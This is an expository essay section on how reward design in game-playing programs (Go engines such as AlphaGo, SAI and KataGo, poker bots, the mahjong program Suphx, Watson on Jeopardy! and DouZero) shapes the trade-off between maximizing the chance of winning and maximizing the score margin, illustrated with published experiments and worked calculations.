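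Other moves that lose points may be neither kind. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan analyses a self-play game in which White's move 126 definitely lost territory. Black's win rate was 56% twenty moves earlier and 53% shortly afterwards, so the game was nearly even, with no lead to protect and no saturation. Fan called the move a mistake. Ten moves later White again seemed to give away points. Fan and two world champions, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, studied the position for several hours before concluding that the move had a tactical purpose in the fight for the centre. A weaker player would probably have judged both moves to be lazy play.

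Another option is to have a second program evaluate the position, but programs differ greatly in how quickly their estimates approach 0% or 100%. Uberdude, in *How is your positional judgement?*, mentions a game in which the Go program ELF gave Black a 96.5% chance of winning. KataGo, which also estimates the score, gave Black 68% and a lead of 7.8 points. A safe move can therefore gain at most 3.5 percentage points by ELF's estimate and 32 by KataGo's, so the same quiet move by Black could seem to make little difference to someone using ELF but look protective to someone using KataGo. Uberdude adds that a version of ELF gives White more than 98.5% if Black passes on the first move.

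Changing the komi tests more directly whether a program could have won by more. In 2019 SAI, set to maximize only its chance of winning, played a match on the 9 by 9 board against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of about professional strength. SAI won the first game by 2.5 points as White. The organizers lowered SAI's komi by two points after each win, and it won at 5.5 and 3.5 before losing at 1.5. The first result therefore probably understated how many points SAI could have won by. This agrees with the analysis by Morandin and colleagues, which found that SAI played suboptimal moves from move 20 of that game onwards. The match had only one game at each komi, so it illustrates the lost margin but doesn't measure it precisely. The same test wouldn't work with AlphaGo's value network, which was trained only for a komi of 7.5.

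### Before the endgame

If AlphaGo's style really includes protective slack, the slack should also appear in the middle of the game, when the leader can still lose. Master's games against humans fit this. Redmond said that Master had an early advantage in almost all of them and was good at simplifying complicated positions and ending games early.

The self-play games look quite different. In the American Go E-Journal, Redmond describes fighting throughout the second game, and he says that in the sixth AlphaGo "shows its bias for complications" when White allows a dangerous ko (a fight in which the players can keep recapturing the same stone) in the corner. A later instalment of the journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* covers another game that ends in a half-point difference after a lot of fighting. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, DeepMind describes the program's style before Wuzhen in terms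 of flexibility and "a keen sense of risk and reward", and doesn't mention caution.

Most of this fighting is not evidence against protective slack. Two copies of the same program are usually close to even, and under the rule that compares the mean margin with its spread, safety is worth no points in an even game. A better test is a position where one side has a clear lead while much of the board is unsettled.

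The tenth game seems to be one of them. According to the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond Reviews* (2017), White was ahead at move 113 and a peaceful endgame looked likely. By move 121 White had given away about 20 points in an unexpected trade, and the fight that followed put ten groups in danger. A player trying to protect a lead would not normally do this.

But the lead was Redmond's estimate, and professionals have misjudged AlphaGo's leads. In the self-play game that Fan analysed, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang thought the position before move 84 was totally one-sided in White's favour, but AlphaGo's win rate for White was 51.5%. If White's estimate in the tenth game was similar, White had no lead to protect.

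In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), Redmond says that late in one game against AlphaGo Zero, a stronger opponent, Master seemed to return to the quieter style it had used against the human professionals, "closing up shop" as if it were winning. He suspected that Master had misread a sequence some 60 moves long and was not winning.

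## What happens when Go programs are rewarded for score

Game records show AlphaGo losing points, but not whether it would have kept them if DeepMind had rewarded it for points. To find out, researchers have to change a program's objective and as little else as possible.

### Training on the score alone

In theory, a program that maximizes its margin should also win every game it can. If a player can force a win, the move with the largest margin under perfect play is a winning move. But Go programmers have long believed that this kind of training fails. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), an earlier paper on SAI that tested it on a 7 by 7 board, called the score a less robust reward than the result (a win or loss) and noted that the strongest programs use the result.

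Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, including all six developers of SAI, tested the belief in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022). They trained a program called Leela Zero Score by self-play on a 9 by 9 board, using the same procedure as for SAI, except that its network learned to predict the final score difference. After 1.4 million games, the run met a stopping rule they had set in advance. The SAI run used for comparison had learned from wins and losses over about 1.5 million games.

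Leela Zero Score learned to play valid Go, but it lost 14 of 15 games to a strong human amateur. According to the amateur's analysis, the program refused to sacrifice a few points to improve its chance of winning, and it overreached in balanced positions where it could have won narrowly. It lost games because it didn't make protective slack moves.

Leela Zero Score won 98.5% of its games against an SAI network rated about 2000, 92.5% at 2500, 48% at 3000 and 15.5% at 3500. Pasqualini and colleagues estimate that the strongest version of Leela Zero Score was about 1,500 points weaker than the strongest SAI. Under the rating formula, a gap of that size means it would win about one game in 5,600 against that SAI.

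That last number is an extrapolation. By the same formula, a program that breaks even against an opponent rated 3000 should beat one rated 3500 about 5% of the time, and Leela Zero Score did so three times as often, so the formula may exaggerate how badly it would do against the best SAI network. But the gap is too large for this to explain it, and Leela Zero Score was weaker at every stage of training. After about 200,000 games, the two programs' ratings rose roughly in parallel.

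The choice that one of AlphaGo's creators described, between 20 points at 80% and 1½ points at 99%, shows what probably goes wrong. Suppose that the program loses by 20 points whenever it loses. The average margins are then

$$0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 20 = 12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99 \times 1.5 - 0.01 \times 20 \approx 1.3.$$

A search that averages scores picks the 20-point move and loses one game in five instead of one in a hundred.

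A perfect player would never face this choice because it would know whether the 20-point move wins, so the 80% reflects what the program can't calculate. On this basis, Pasqualini and colleagues argue that a program with only approximate knowledge of Go is in the same position as a player in a game of chance, and that the uncertainty of a position acts like variance in the score. They analyse games in which randomness replaces Go's complexity, and show that a losing player who wants to win chooses moves that increase the variance of the score, as the ratio of mean margin to standard deviation predicts. A program trained on the score has no reason to increase the variance.

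### A game where score works better

Rewarding the score sometimes works well. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two versions of the same Monte Carlo tree search in Carcassonne, a board game in which players draw landscape tiles at random and place them to score points. One version received +1, 0 or −1 for the result, and the other received the difference in scores. The score version won 48 of 50 games when it moved second and 45 of 50 when it moved first.

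An earlier paper, *Playing Carcassonne with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020), gives a reason for using the score. A program that receives only the result can't detect chances to widen a lead or narrow a deficit, and it needs to do both to win. The programs in the 2021 comparison ran only 400 simulations per move and had no trained network. With so few samples, a score probably gives the search much more information than a win or a loss. When the available moves carry similar risk, the move with the best average margin is usually also the most likely to win.

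Rewarding score may help when a search is too shallow to estimate the chance of winning well, and hurt when the program has to choose between a safe move and a higher-scoring one. This is a guess about why the results differ between Carcassonne and Go, since the games differ in many other ways. *CoupVisor* (2026) reports that the choice of reward can matter more than the choice of learning method in the bluffing card game Coup, too.

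### Imaginary komi

Another approach is to keep training on wins and losses and change only how the program chooses its moves. Go programmers were already doing this before neural networks, using a method called dynamic komi that Petr Baudis described in 2011. When a program wins nearly all of its simulated games, it gives its opponent extra imaginary komi until it wins closer to half of them. A typical rule changed the komi whenever the share of simulated wins fell outside a range such as 40% to 60%.

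SAI does something similar, but its network learns how the win probability changes with the komi. The usual network gives one number for the chance of winning, while SAI's gives two, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The win probability with $x$ imaginary bonus points is then

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha + k + x)}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the expected margin on the board for the player to move, and $k$ is the komi, which is positive for White and negative for Black. Their sum is the expected lead. The steepness of the curve is again $\beta$, which is higher when the estimate is more certain.

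A finished game shows only who won at one komi, which isn't enough to learn a whole curve. Morandin and colleagues therefore used branching, in which each position in a self-play game had a 2% chance of starting a new game, with the komi reset so that the network rated the position as even. A position where White was 20 points ahead could become a close game with a very unusual komi. In their earlier work on the 7 by 7 board, the network didn't learn accurate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without this step.

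At playing time, a setting called $\lambda$ controls how much of its lead the program ignores. SAI finds the number of bonus points $x_\lambda$ at which its win probability would be

$$\rho(x_\lambda) = \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \lambda)\,\rho(0).$$

When $\lambda = 0$, $x_\lambda$ is zero and the program plays to win, while at $\lambda = 1$ it subtracts its entire lead and plays as if the game were even. A second setting, $\mu$, which is never larger than $\lambda$, gives another point in the same way, and the search uses the average of $\rho$ between the two points. This average includes the real win probability when $\mu = 0$ and is just the reduced win probability when $\mu = \lambda$. SAI calculates both points before comparing moves, so it judges every move under the same imaginary handicap.

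This solves the problem of saturation. In the example of the eight-point lead with $\beta = 1$, losing a point lowers the win probability by only 0.06 percentage points. If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both 0.5, SAI sets its target win probability halfway between 99.97% and 50%, at about 75%, and reaches it by giving the opponent 6.9 imaginary points. Losing a real point now lowers the value from 75% to 52%, which a search can easily detect.

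### What the extra points cost

Morandin and colleagues tested every setting with the same three strong networks, so differences between the rows below come from the objective, not from training. Each network played White against a copy of itself and against the weakest network in the experiments. The copies played only to win.

| Setting | Wins against a copy | Winning margin | Wins against the weakest | Winning margin |
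|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play to win ($\lambda = \mu = 0$) | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$, $\mu = 0$ | 61.8% | 11.4 | 96.8% | 12.3 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ | 50.8% | 16.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 1$ | 43.8% | 15.5 | 80.8% | 31.2 |

The greediest setting raised the average winning margin against the weakest opponent from 7.5 points to 31.2, but it also raised the share of lost games from about 3% to 19%. Against an equal opponent, the networks won far fewer games and gained fewer points. The margins are averaged over won games only, so they leave out how many points the program lost by when its risky play failed.

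The results for Black are worse. SAI estimates that a fair komi on a 9 by 9 board is 7 points, so at 7.5 Black begins slightly behind. The networks won 30% of their games as Black against copies of themselves when playing to win, but 0.5% with $\lambda = \mu = 1$. When a program is behind, this setting adds imaginary points to its score, so it plays as if the game were even and doesn't take the risks it needs to catch up.

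To avoid this, Morandin and colleagues also tried turning on score-seeking only when the estimated win probability was above 50% or 70%. These are the results for White.

| Setting | Wins against a copy | Winning margin | Wins against the weakest | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.5$, $\mu = 0$, above 50% | 64.2% | 17.4 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$, above 50% | 52.5% | 22.2 | 90.7% | 36.2 |
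| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$, above 70% | 60.0% | 17.1 | 89.5% | 30.8 |

Against a copy, the threshold recovered nearly all of Black's lost wins but only some of White's. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, Black won 0.8% of games without a threshold, 26.8% with the 50% threshold and 28.7% with the 70% one. White's win rate rose from 50.8% to 60.0% with the higher threshold, compared with 69.2% when playing only to win.

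The mildest setting with a threshold raised White's winning margin against the weakest network from 7.5 to 17.7 points without lowering the win rate. The program had therefore been giving up about ten points per game that it could have kept at no risk. Against an equal opponent, the same setting added 8.5 points to the average winning margin but lowered the win rate by five percentage points, so giving up some of those points had made winning more likely. The drop in win rate is less certain, because the three networks' win rates varied by more than five percentage points around their average.

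The baseline games also suggest that networks playing to win give up points when they are ahead. These networks beat the weakest opponent 97.2% of the time with either colour, but by an average of 17.4 points as Black and 7.5 as White. White has the komi from the first move, so it can safely give up points sooner than Black, which must first win them on the board. The colours also lead to different openings, which could explain some of the difference.

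For SAI's match against Hayashi Kozo, a Japanese professional, the researchers mainly wanted to win, so they turned off score-seeking by setting $\lambda$ and $\mu$ to zero. SAI won all three games, and the researchers suspected that it began to play suboptimal moves after move 27 of the first.

### KataGo's bonus for points

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, uses the score both when it generates its training games and when it plays. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that he added the score to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. KataGo maximizes the expected value of

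$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right),$$

where $x$ is the final margin and $b$ is the width of the board. The first term is AlphaGo's objective. The second is a bonus for points, and $c$ sets its weight. Wu started the main training run with $c = 0.5$ and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

The arctangent makes the bonus level off before it reaches $c$. On a full board with $c = 0.4$, finishing 10 points above $x_0$ adds 0.12, 20 points adds 0.21 and 40 points adds 0.29. A small chance of an enormous win therefore adds little. Wu notes that the curve also keeps the program from avoiding small risks of losing many points.

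At the start of each search, KataGo sets $x_0$ to the average final margin its network predicts for the current position. This keeps the steep part of the curve near the likely result. If $x_0$ stayed at zero, a program 30 points ahead would gain less than a third as much from the next point as from the first. Centring the curve also means that a wider spread of results does not change the bonus if the spread is the same on both sides of the average, so any preference for safe or risky moves then has to come from the win term.

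Under this formula, one extra point near $x_0$ adds about 0.013 to the utility, and one extra percentage point of win probability adds 0.02. KataGo should therefore give up a point only if doing so raises its win probability by at least two-thirds of a percentage point. This threshold is somewhat lower when the final margin is very uncertain, because the flatter parts of the curve then count for more. At the eight-point lead in the SAI example, losing a point lowers the utility more than ten times as much as it would without the bonus, so slack moves made purely out of indifference should mostly disappear.

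KataGo should still give up points to protect a win. In the choice between an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and a 99% chance of winning by 1½, the safer move is worth 0.38 more in the win term. The score term would offset at most 0.23 of that, even if the riskier move always finished 20 points ahead and $x_0$ lay where it favoured that move most. KataGo would therefore choose the safer move, as AlphaGo would, while Leela Zero Score's objective favours the riskier one.

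The average margin in KataGo's formula can differ from its lead, the number of points that would make the game even, because two copies of a program that continue from a won position don't play for every point. Forum users objected to KataGo calling this average "points". In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, lightvector (Wu's username) replied that he would keep the old value in the utility even if KataGo reported another. He was nervous that swapping the values would break the mathematics of adding the two terms.

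### How strong a score-aware program can be

KataGo is the best evidence that attention to the score needn't make a program weak. It won three 400-game matches on a full board against ELF, the Go program that Facebook trained to win, taking between 239 and 254 games in each. Wu estimated that KataGo reached that strength with about 1.4 years of computing time on a single graphics processor, while ELF needed about 74 years.

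Most of that difference doesn't come from the score bonus. Wu changed many parts of the training at once, and he measured their effects by leaving them out one at a time in runs of about two days. One run left out the network's predictions of the final score and of who would own each intersection. The program's rating fell from 1329 to 1139, and it needed about 1.65 times as much training as the full program to reach that lower rating. Wu's explanation is that the network can learn which part of the board it misjudged from a map of who owned each intersection, but not from the result alone.

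But that run changed what the network predicted, and the search could have used the same win-or-lose objective with or without those predictions. The experiment shows that the margin is useful information, but not that maximizing it helps. Wu describes no run without the score bonus and gives no winning margins, so we can't tell from his paper whether the bonus makes KataGo lose any games or how many points the bonus gains.

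*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2019) argues that a program trained only to win can lose games by playing slack moves, which occasionally erode its advantage until the result changes. This conflicts with the forum summary of Redmond's reviews, which reports that careless endgame moves in AlphaGo's self-play games never cost the leader the win.

Schmidt and colleagues give no Go games as evidence, but they tested the idea on a simple game with two chess kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by reaching the far side or capturing the other king, and a game that goes on too long is a draw. Programs that learned only from wins, draws and losses took a long time to stop making moves that still won in theory but delayed the end. These delays could let a perfect opponent hold out for a draw. An extra reward for quick wins solved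 this. The time limit matters, since a program in Go can waste points without running out of moves.

They also criticize KataGo's bonus as an improvised curve that Wu tuned by hand, although they accept that it works well in practice. Their alternative ranks every outcome, for example by margin, and sets a player's reward to the fraction of recent self-play games whose outcomes rank below its own. With this method, nobody has to decide how many points a percentage point of winning chance is worth. On the small board it learned perfect play in about the same time as the ordinary method, but they left Go for future work.

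### Board size and single runs

The clearest result against score training comes from a single run of Leela Zero Score on a small board. Such runs vary a great deal. The first of SAI's two 9 by 9 runs had sudden drops in strength but soon recovered, and the second lost some of its progress around its 200th generation of networks. Bad luck could explain part of Leela Zero Score's weakness, but probably not all of it, since the gap between it and SAI was steady throughout training. SAI also isn't an exact control, because its network outputs a whole curve, while Leela Zero Score's outputs a score.

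Playing for a larger margin may look worse on a 9 by 9 board than it would on a full one. If 7 points is the fair komi, White's best result against perfect play at 7.5 is a win by half a point, and White can win by more only if Black makes a mistake. One failed invasion can also decide a 9 by 9 game, while a full board leaves more time to recover. On the other hand, a longer game gives a score-seeking program more chances to overreach, so playing for margin could turn out either better or worse on a full board.

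Repeating the Leela Zero Score experiment on a full board would take a lot of computing power. Morandin and colleagues trained SAI on two PCs with entry-level graphics cards, while KataGo's main run used up to 28 data-centre processors for 19 days. Testing KataGo's bonus would take much less. The simplest test, which needs no training, would be to set $c$ to zero in the finished program and have it play the unchanged version. To learn what the bonus does during training as well, Wu could have added one more two-day run to those he had already made.

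## Poker, mahjong and quiz betting

Unlike AlphaGo, which is known for playing safe when ahead, the best-known poker programs don't protect a lead. They maximize chips and play every hand without regard to who won the earlier ones. A program has a reason to protect a lead only if its reward depends on its final standing, and tournament poker shows that even then it doesn't always have one.

### What the poker programs maximize

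In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with everyone else. The players bet over four rounds. The pot goes to the last player who hasn't folded or, if several remain, to the one with the best hand. Two players make forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, before the deal. In the no-limit version, a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

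Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe a program for the two-player game that tries to play close to a Nash equilibrium. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium strategy is the one with the highest expected winnings against an opponent who responds as well as possible:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_{\sigma}\ \min_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\text{chips that } \sigma \text{ wins against } \tau].$$

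AlphaGo's training reduces the margin to a win or a loss before averaging. DeepStack averages the chips themselves.

To maximize its chance of finishing a match ahead, a program would need to know the match score and the number of hands left. DeepStack's neural network takes in the face-up cards, the probability of each private hand and the size of the pot relative to the stacks, but not the match score. The stacks don't reveal the score either, because both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Poker players call this format "Doyle's Game", after the professional Doyle Brunson. The Annual Computer Poker Competition uses it so that every hand is an independent sample of the same game.

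*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, which used the same format when it played four specialist professionals in January 2017. Over 120,000 hands it won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 17,600 in total. Professionals consider 5 per 100 a sizable margin. A player who folds every hand loses 75 per 100, so if Libratus's lead grew at a steady rate, it could have folded every hand after roughly the first 100,000 and still won the match. Libratus kept playing each hand for chips, although a program that maximized only its chance of winning the match would have gained nothing by playing the last 20,000 hands well.

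The humans also had a reason to keep trying to win chips after the match was lost. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 of the prize pool depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four.

Pluribus, a later program for six players, also started each hand afresh. Every player began with $10,000, which let Brown and Sandholm (2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*) treat the hands as separate samples. They paid the professionals between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their results, to match the incentives of a normal cash game as closely as possible. Facebook AI also reported the outcome in chips, at about $5 per hand if each chip were worth a dollar. The theory behind Pluribus's search guarantees a sound strategy only with two players, so it is harder to say exactly what the program achieves with six, but its payoff was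 still in chips.

Resetting the stacks makes results easier to measure, but ordinary cash games don't do it. In those games, a player who has won a lot can bet more on the next hand, which changes the best strategy. But a chip is worth the same whether a player is ahead or behind, so a player maximizing expected winnings has no reason to protect a lead.

### Caution about being exploited

Equilibrium play does involve a kind of restraint. For example, there might be 100 chips in the pot with one bet left to make. Player A holds a hand that is certain either to win or to lose, and player B can't tell which. A bets 100. If B calls, B risks 100 chips to win 200, so when one third of A's bets are bluffs, calling gains nothing on average:

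$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 200 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 100 = 0.$$

If B folds 80% of the time, which is far too often, each bluff earns A an average of $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = 60$ chips. A would then win the most by bluffing with every losing hand, but B could notice and start calling every time. An equilibrium player keeps its bluffs at one third of its bets and gives up the extra chips.

This restraint protects A against an opponent who adapts. It doesn't depend on the score. A would bluff just as often on the first hand of a match as on the last, whether it was a million chips ahead or a million behind. Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus, for the most part, did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes, because doing so would have made it exploitable too. It used their bet sizes to find gaps in its own strategy and computed improvements overnight.

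Brown and Sandholm use the word "conservative" for a flaw in earlier versions of a technique used by Libratus. Libratus recalculates its strategy in detail for the later part of a hand, and the new strategy must not give the opponent a better result than the original did. Earlier versions of this technique used upper bounds on what the opponent could have won. Brown and Sandholm write that this tended to produce "overly conservative" strategies, so Libratus used estimates instead.

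A search method that predates Pluribus had a similar problem. It looked only a limited distance ahead, then let the opponent choose among several ways of playing on while the program had to stick to one. This gave the opponent too much power and made the program defensive. Pluribus lets both sides choose. The caution in both problems came from overrating the opponent, and a program with this flaw would have been as timid when losing as when winning.

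Protection against exploitation can prevent large losses. Moravčík and colleagues tested several programs with a method that uses a program's betting probabilities to search for profitable responses. It won more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands from each of four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Against DeepStack, it lost more than 35 big blinds per 100 hands. The method only finds a lower bound on how much a program can lose, so DeepStack may have weaknesses that it missed.

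### What a chip is worth in a tournament

Tournaments change what a chip is worth because players can't cash in their chips. They play until they run out, and the prizes depend on the order in which they finish.

Poker players often use the Independent Chip Model to estimate how much prize money a stack is worth. It sets each player's chance of coming first equal to their share of the chips, then applies the same rule to the remaining players for second place. If three players have 4,000 chips each and the remaining prizes are $50, $30 and $20, each player has a one-in-three chance of each prize, so each stack is worth $33.33.

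Two of the players now go all in against each other. The loser finishes third and gets $20. The winner has 8,000 of the 12,000 chips, which gives a two-thirds chance of $50 and a one-third chance of $30. That stack is worth $43.33, so doubling the chips has raised their value by only 30%. At even odds, each of the two expects $31.67, which is $1.67 less than before, and the player who stayed out gains $3.33. To break even, a player needs to win the all-in 57% of the time, compared with 50% in a cash game.

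So a tournament player should be more cautious, but the caution doesn't increase with the lead. If the stacks are 8,000, 2,000 and 2,000, the model gives these break-even points for an all-in between the leader and one of the others.

| Player | Value now | Value after winning | Value after losing | Needed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (8,000) | $42.67 | $46.67 | $38.50 | 51% |
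| Short stack (2,000) | $28.67 | $34.00 | $20.00 | 62% |

The leader can gamble at nearly even odds because losing 2,000 chips wouldn't knock them out. A short-stacked player who gambles risks elimination, and gains by waiting for the other short stack to go out first. The leader can therefore bet aggressively against players for whom calling is too risky. The model is only a rule of thumb that ignores skill and forced bets, but it suggests the opposite of the usual pattern, in which the player who is ahead plays safe.

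### When two players remain

When only two players remain in a poker tournament, both are sure of at least the second prize and play for the difference between second and first. All that matters now is whether they win, as in Go. *A Near-Optimal Strategy for a Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker Tournament* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) studied this final stage with 8,000 chips on the table and blinds of 300 and 600, as in some small tournaments on the website PartyPoker.

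They limited their player to going all in or folding in each hand, while the opponent could make any legal move. This makes the calculation manageable, because there is no more betting once the player is all in, and only 169 kinds of starting hand matter. The state of the tournament is the number of chips each player has and who posts which blind. Counting chips in steps of 50 gave 318 positions.

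For each position, they solved the next hand as a small game whose payoffs were the chances of winning the tournament from the positions the hand could lead to. They didn't know these chances in advance, so they began with one guess too low and another too high, and solved all 318 hands repeatedly until the two met. This took about 20,000 linear programs (a standard type of optimization problem) and two weeks of processor time.

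The resulting strategy's chance of winning is within 1.4 percentage points of the best possible. Even going all in on every hand comes within 5.3 points, because the blinds are so large compared with the stacks.

According to a rule from the poker writer David Sklansky, a player's chance of winning is about equal to their share of the chips. He argues that a player who brings 2,000 of the 8,000 chips to an even contest should expect to leave with 2,000. The only possible final stacks are 0 and 8,000, so the player must win a quarter of the time. A calculation showed that the rule is fairly accurate.

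If each extra chip adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, maximizing that chance is nearly the same as maximizing chips, and a player has little reason to be more careful when ahead. Miltersen and Sørensen tested this by giving their player the strategy that wins the most chips in each hand, as in a cash game. Its chance of winning the tournament fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. At many stack sizes, the win-maximizer was slightly more willing to gamble. With 4,000 chips each, for example, it went all in from the small blind a little more often than the cash-game strategy did.

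A leader in Go or basketball can protect a lead because the game will end soon. This tournament has no fixed end, and the leader has to win all the opponent's chips. A player who folds loses 300 or 600 chips a hand, so folding can't protect a lead for long.

The result depends on neither player having an edge. A player with a 55% chance of winning every bet, who holds 1,000 of the 8,000 chips, maximizes expected chips by staking everything each time. This requires winning three bets in a row, which happens 17% of the time. Staking 100 chips at a time instead wins all 8,000 about 87% of the time, because the small advantage has many chances to add up, so careful play is better here even though the player is far behind. This kind of case is behind a warning in an abstract in *Papers by topic, in reverse chronological order*, a list of Sørensen's publications, that maximizing expectation in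 each round can be "arbitrarily bad".

### Mahjong and the final ranking

A game of Japanese mahjong on Tenhou, a popular online platform, lasts 8 to 12 rounds. In each round four players draw and discard tiles, and the first to complete a winning hand scores points. Each player's final reward depends on their rank by total points.

*Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a mahjong program from Microsoft Research Asia and the difficulty of choosing its reward. Rewarding every round by the game's final rank can't separate the well-played rounds from the bad ones. The points from a single round can mislead, because a player with a big lead in the last round may sensibly let someone in third or fourth place win that round.

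Their solution was to train a network, $\Phi$, on the game records of top human players to predict the final reward from the rounds played so far. The reward for round $k$ is the change in that prediction,

$$\Phi(x^k) - \Phi(x^{k-1}),$$

where $x^k$ describes the game up to the end of round $k$. If a round raises the predicted reward from 0.6 to 0.8, the program receives 0.2, no matter how many points it won. It can receive a positive reward for a round in which it lost points but secured first place.

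The researchers compared a version trained on the predicted final reward with one trained on the points in each round. Both started from the same model, which imitated human players, and trained on 1.5 million games. Each then played a million games against three copies of a weaker program, and the version trained on the predicted final reward reached a better long-term ranking.

The two versions play differently in one last-round position, where the program has a big lead and a good hand. The version trained on points makes a risky discard that could win the round. The version trained on the final reward makes a protective slack move by throwing away a tile that another player has just discarded safely, and it finishes first.

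Suphx also has a hand-written rule for the last round. If it completes a winning hand but would still finish fourth, it doesn't declare the win, because that would end the game without improving its rank.

In another last-round position, Suphx needed more than 12,000 points to escape fourth place, but its hand offered an easy win worth less. The program first simulated 100,000 ways the round could go and adjusted its strategy to the hand. It then chose a discard that made winning less likely but would make a win worth enough points, and it escaped fourth place. The version that played on Tenhou didn't use this technique because it was too slow for the site's time limits.

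Li and colleagues compare Suphx's results over 5,760 games on Tenhou with those of two earlier programs, Bakuuchi and NAGA, and a group of top human players. The last column shows how often a player "deals in", which means discarding the tile that completes an opponent's hand.

| Player | First place | Fourth place | Rounds won | Deal-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi | 28.0% | 22.4% | 23.07% | 12.16% |
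| NAGA | 25.6% | 21.1% | 22.69% | 11.42% |
| Top humans | 28.0% | 20.5% | not given | not given |
| Suphx | 29.3% | 18.7% | 22.83% | 10.06% |

Suphx won about as many rounds as the other two programs while dealing in less often. It finished fourth 1.8 percentage points less often than the top humans. That difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

These figures show that Suphx defends well, but they are weaker evidence that it protects its leads, because they combine rounds in which it was ahead with rounds in which it was behind. Bakuuchi and NAGA learned without reinforcement learning, so the reward isn't the only difference between them and Suphx. Tenhou's ranking system also makes it especially important to avoid fourth place, so a program that adapts to it should be careful in most positions, including many where it has no lead.

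### Wagers on Jeopardy!

IBM's question-answering computer Watson faced a similar problem on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) identify four strategic decisions in the game: two wagers, the choice of the next question, and whether to try to answer. They simulated the game to optimize Watson's decisions and found that strategies that account for the state of the game can raise a player's chance of winning significantly compared with simple rules of thumb.

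The last wager of the game, Final Jeopardy, shows why the state of the game matters. Each player secretly bets any part of their total on the same question. Suppose the leader has $20,000 and a 70% chance of answering correctly, while the only opponent has $12,000 and a 50% chance, and bets everything. If the two answers are independent, the leader's options look like this.

| Leader's wager | Chance of winning | Expected final total |
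|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $20,000 |
| $4,001 | 85% | $21,600 |
| $20,000 | 70% | $28,000 |

The middle wager is the smallest one that wins if both players are right, because it puts the leader on $24,001 against the opponent's $24,000. If the leader is wrong, they keep $15,999, which is enough to win if the opponent is also wrong. Betting everything gives the highest expected total, but leaves both players on zero if both are wrong.

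A win-maximizer therefore bets $4,001 and gives up $6,400 in expected money. Betting nothing is the worst of the three options, although it looks more cautious, because the leader then loses whenever the opponent is right.

A human contestant has a different problem because the winner of an ordinary game keeps their total. The leader's expected winnings are $28,000 from betting everything and about $19,200 from betting $4,001. Betting everything is better for a contestant who only wants money from this game, but the winner also returns to play another.

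If the leader had $30,000 instead, any wager below $6,000 would guarantee a win. A program that maximized only its chance of winning would rate all these wagers equally, regardless of the money at stake, just as a Go program with the same goal gives no value to extra points.

### The doubling bomb

In the games so far, ignoring the size of a win makes a program give up points or money, but it can also make a program gamble with them. DouDizhu is a popular Chinese card game in which one player, the Landlord, plays against a team of two Peasants. A side wins when one of its players is the first to get rid of all their cards. Each time someone plays a bomb, a type of strong card combination, the points at stake double.

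In *DouZero*, Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained two versions of a program for the card game DouDizhu. One received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the other received the number of points won or lost. The version trained on wins played bombs aggressively even when it was going to lose, because a bomb couldn't make the loss worse than −1. The version trained on points was very cautious with bombs.

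A simple calculation shows where the difference comes from. With a stake of $S$ points and a chance $p$ of winning, the expected result is

$$S \times (2p - 1).$$

A player that maximizes its chance of winning will always play a bomb that raises that chance from 30% to 35%. But its expected result drops from −0.4 to −0.6 points, because the bomb doubles a stake that the player will probably lose. A player that maximizes points gains from playing the bomb only if it raises the chance of winning above 40%.

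The calculation reverses for a player who is likely to win. At 70%, a points-maximizer should play the bomb even if it lowers the chance of winning to 61%, since the expected result still rises from 0.4 to 0.44, but a win-maximizer should keep it. In this model, the program trained on wins risks too many points when it is losing, while the program trained on points takes risks when it is winning.

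The scoring rule therefore decides what looks cautious. The same indifference to the margin produces quiet endgames in Go and careless doubling in DouDizhu.

Zha and colleagues describe the difference in style but give no count of the bombs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the comparison is cleaner than the one between Leela Zero Score and SAI, because both versions used the same training method. Each version did slightly better than the other on the measure it had trained for, so the penalty for score training was much smaller than in 9 by 9 Go.

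Zha and colleagues entered the win-trained version on Botzone, an online platform that also gives bonus points for particular combinations of cards. It ranked first among 344 programs, although they had not trained it to earn the bonuses. They thought it would very likely have done better if they had trained it on Botzone's scoring.

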